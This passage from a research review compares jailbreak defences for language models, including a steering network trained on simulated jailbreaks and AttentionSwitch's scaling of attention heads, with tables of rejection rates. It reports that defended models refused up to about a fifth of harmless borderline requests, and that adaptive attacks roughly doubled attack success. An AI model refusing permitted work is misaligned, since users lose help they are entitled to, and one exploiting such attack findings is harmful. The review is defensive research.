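where v is a direction found by the search and R sets the size of the change. The search looks for directions that have large, consistent and varied effects on the model, without being told how any real attack works. With 512 directions, between 148 and 267 of them produced a successful simulated jailbreak for a typical request, depending on the model.

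A small network then learns to undo the damage. It gives each activation a score, f(h), that is higher where the model refuses, and at each step it moves the activation uphill:

new h = h + η × ∇f(h).

The gradient ∇f(h) points in the direction that raises the score fastest, and η is the step size. Training makes the gradient large around simulated jailbreaks and close to zero around harmless requests, so ordinary conversations hardly change. This is a form of adversarial training that uses no written attacks. It alternates between searching for simulated jailbreaks that the network can't yet correct and training the network on them.

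The method lowered Mistral's score on the three families in the table to 6.6, slightly better than AlphaSteer's score after training on all six. Average scores over the six families ranged from 4.0 to 5.3 across the three models tested. Simulating only attacks that force one fixed compliant opening gave narrower protection, which is further evidence that the first few words of a response are only part of the problem.

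The method made over-refusal much worse. On harmless requests close to the boundary, refusals rose from 7.4% to 16.6% for Llama 3, from 1.7% to 20.7% for Mistral and from 4.6% to 23.3% for Qwen 2.5. The other defences in the comparison did even worse, but refusing about a fifth of such requests would frustrate many users.

Chen and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on Mistral with one automated attack. The score rose from 7.1 to 12.6 when the attack could optimise against the defended model, and to 15.5 when it could also use the steering network. The undefended model scored 63.3, so the defence still gave most of its protection, but an attacker who knew about it could roughly double the score.

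### Adjusting selected attention heads

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, adjust a smaller part of the model. An *attention head* is a component that gathers information from other tokens in the text, and a model has many of them. AttentionSwitch picks 20% of the heads and multiplies the output of each by

α = e^(ln 5 × tanh(s)),

where s is a number computed from what that head is currently looking for. The multiplier always lies between 0.2 and 5, so it can turn a head down or up but can't change what kind of information it passes on. Training chooses the heads and learns the multipliers together, and leaves the model's own weights untouched.

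The method needs little data. The researchers used 15 harmful requests, paired with refusals in the model's own style, and 15 harmless ones, paired with its ordinary answers. Training took about a minute on average. They tested the method on five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using 2,115 harmful prompts split evenly among nine types of attack, including plain requests.

Their most useful experiment for this question keeps the number of harmful examples at 15 and changes only their type.

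| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.21% | 8.64% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| Automated attacks only | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| Human-written attacks only | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| Five of each | 96.58% | 10.08% |

With 15 harmful examples, training on plain requests alone worked almost exactly as well as training on a mix of all three families. The choice of family still mattered, since a model trained on human-written attacks let through only about half as many harmful prompts as one trained on plain requests. Increasing the mix to 60 harmful examples raised the rejection rate to 99.05%.

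These attacks were static. Obidov and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks against the version trained on plain requests. It rejected 85.23% of the attempts on average, compared with 59.23% for the undefended models. It had rejected 94.7% when the same two types of attack were not adapted to the defence, so adapting them nearly tripled the failure rate, from 5.3% to 14.8%.

The researchers ran all of these tests themselves, and the paper reports no check by an outside group. They supplied their code and data, so others can repeat the work. Their automated grader agreed with a human annotator on 97% of 540 sampled answers, so a large grading error is unlikely.

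All five models already refused most plainly worded harmful requests, and the training answers copied those refusals, so the experiment also can't show that 15 plain requests taught a model what harm is. AttentionSwitch more likely strengthened a response the models had already learned and made it less sensitive to disguise. This fits *Any-Depth Alignment*, in which the signal of harm was present but had little effect on the answer.

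### Wider coverage or a better grasp of harm

Some people think developers can solve the problem by training on enough attack styles. This view has some support, because retraining usually fixes a weakness once somebody has found it, and a strong automated attacker can find weaknesses quickly. Others think no list of styles will ever be complete, so the model has to learn to recognise harmful requests however they are worded.

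The evidence in this area modestly favours the second view. How a method uses its examples seems to matter more than how many attack styles they include. AlphaSteer gained little from its second and third attack families. AttentionSwitch did about as well with no disguised requests as with two kinds, and Chen and colleagues matched the results of training on all six families without using any. Consistency training, which teaches a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one, also supports this view.

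But none of these methods has clearly taught a model to recognise harm. A model that could would resist attackers who adapt to it, and would still answer harmless requests in the same disguises. Chen and colleagues' models refused many more borderline requests after the training, and adaptive attacks weakened both defences. The models were also small, and most had weaker safety training than a current commercial product. GPT-6 Astra comes closer to doing both, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to show which view that supports.

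Developers will need a wide range of attacks for testing, whatever they train on. For training, it would be sensible to start with plain harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones, then add one style of disguise at a time and check whether each improves resistance to the styles not yet used in training. If it doesn't, developers should change the method before paying for more attacks.
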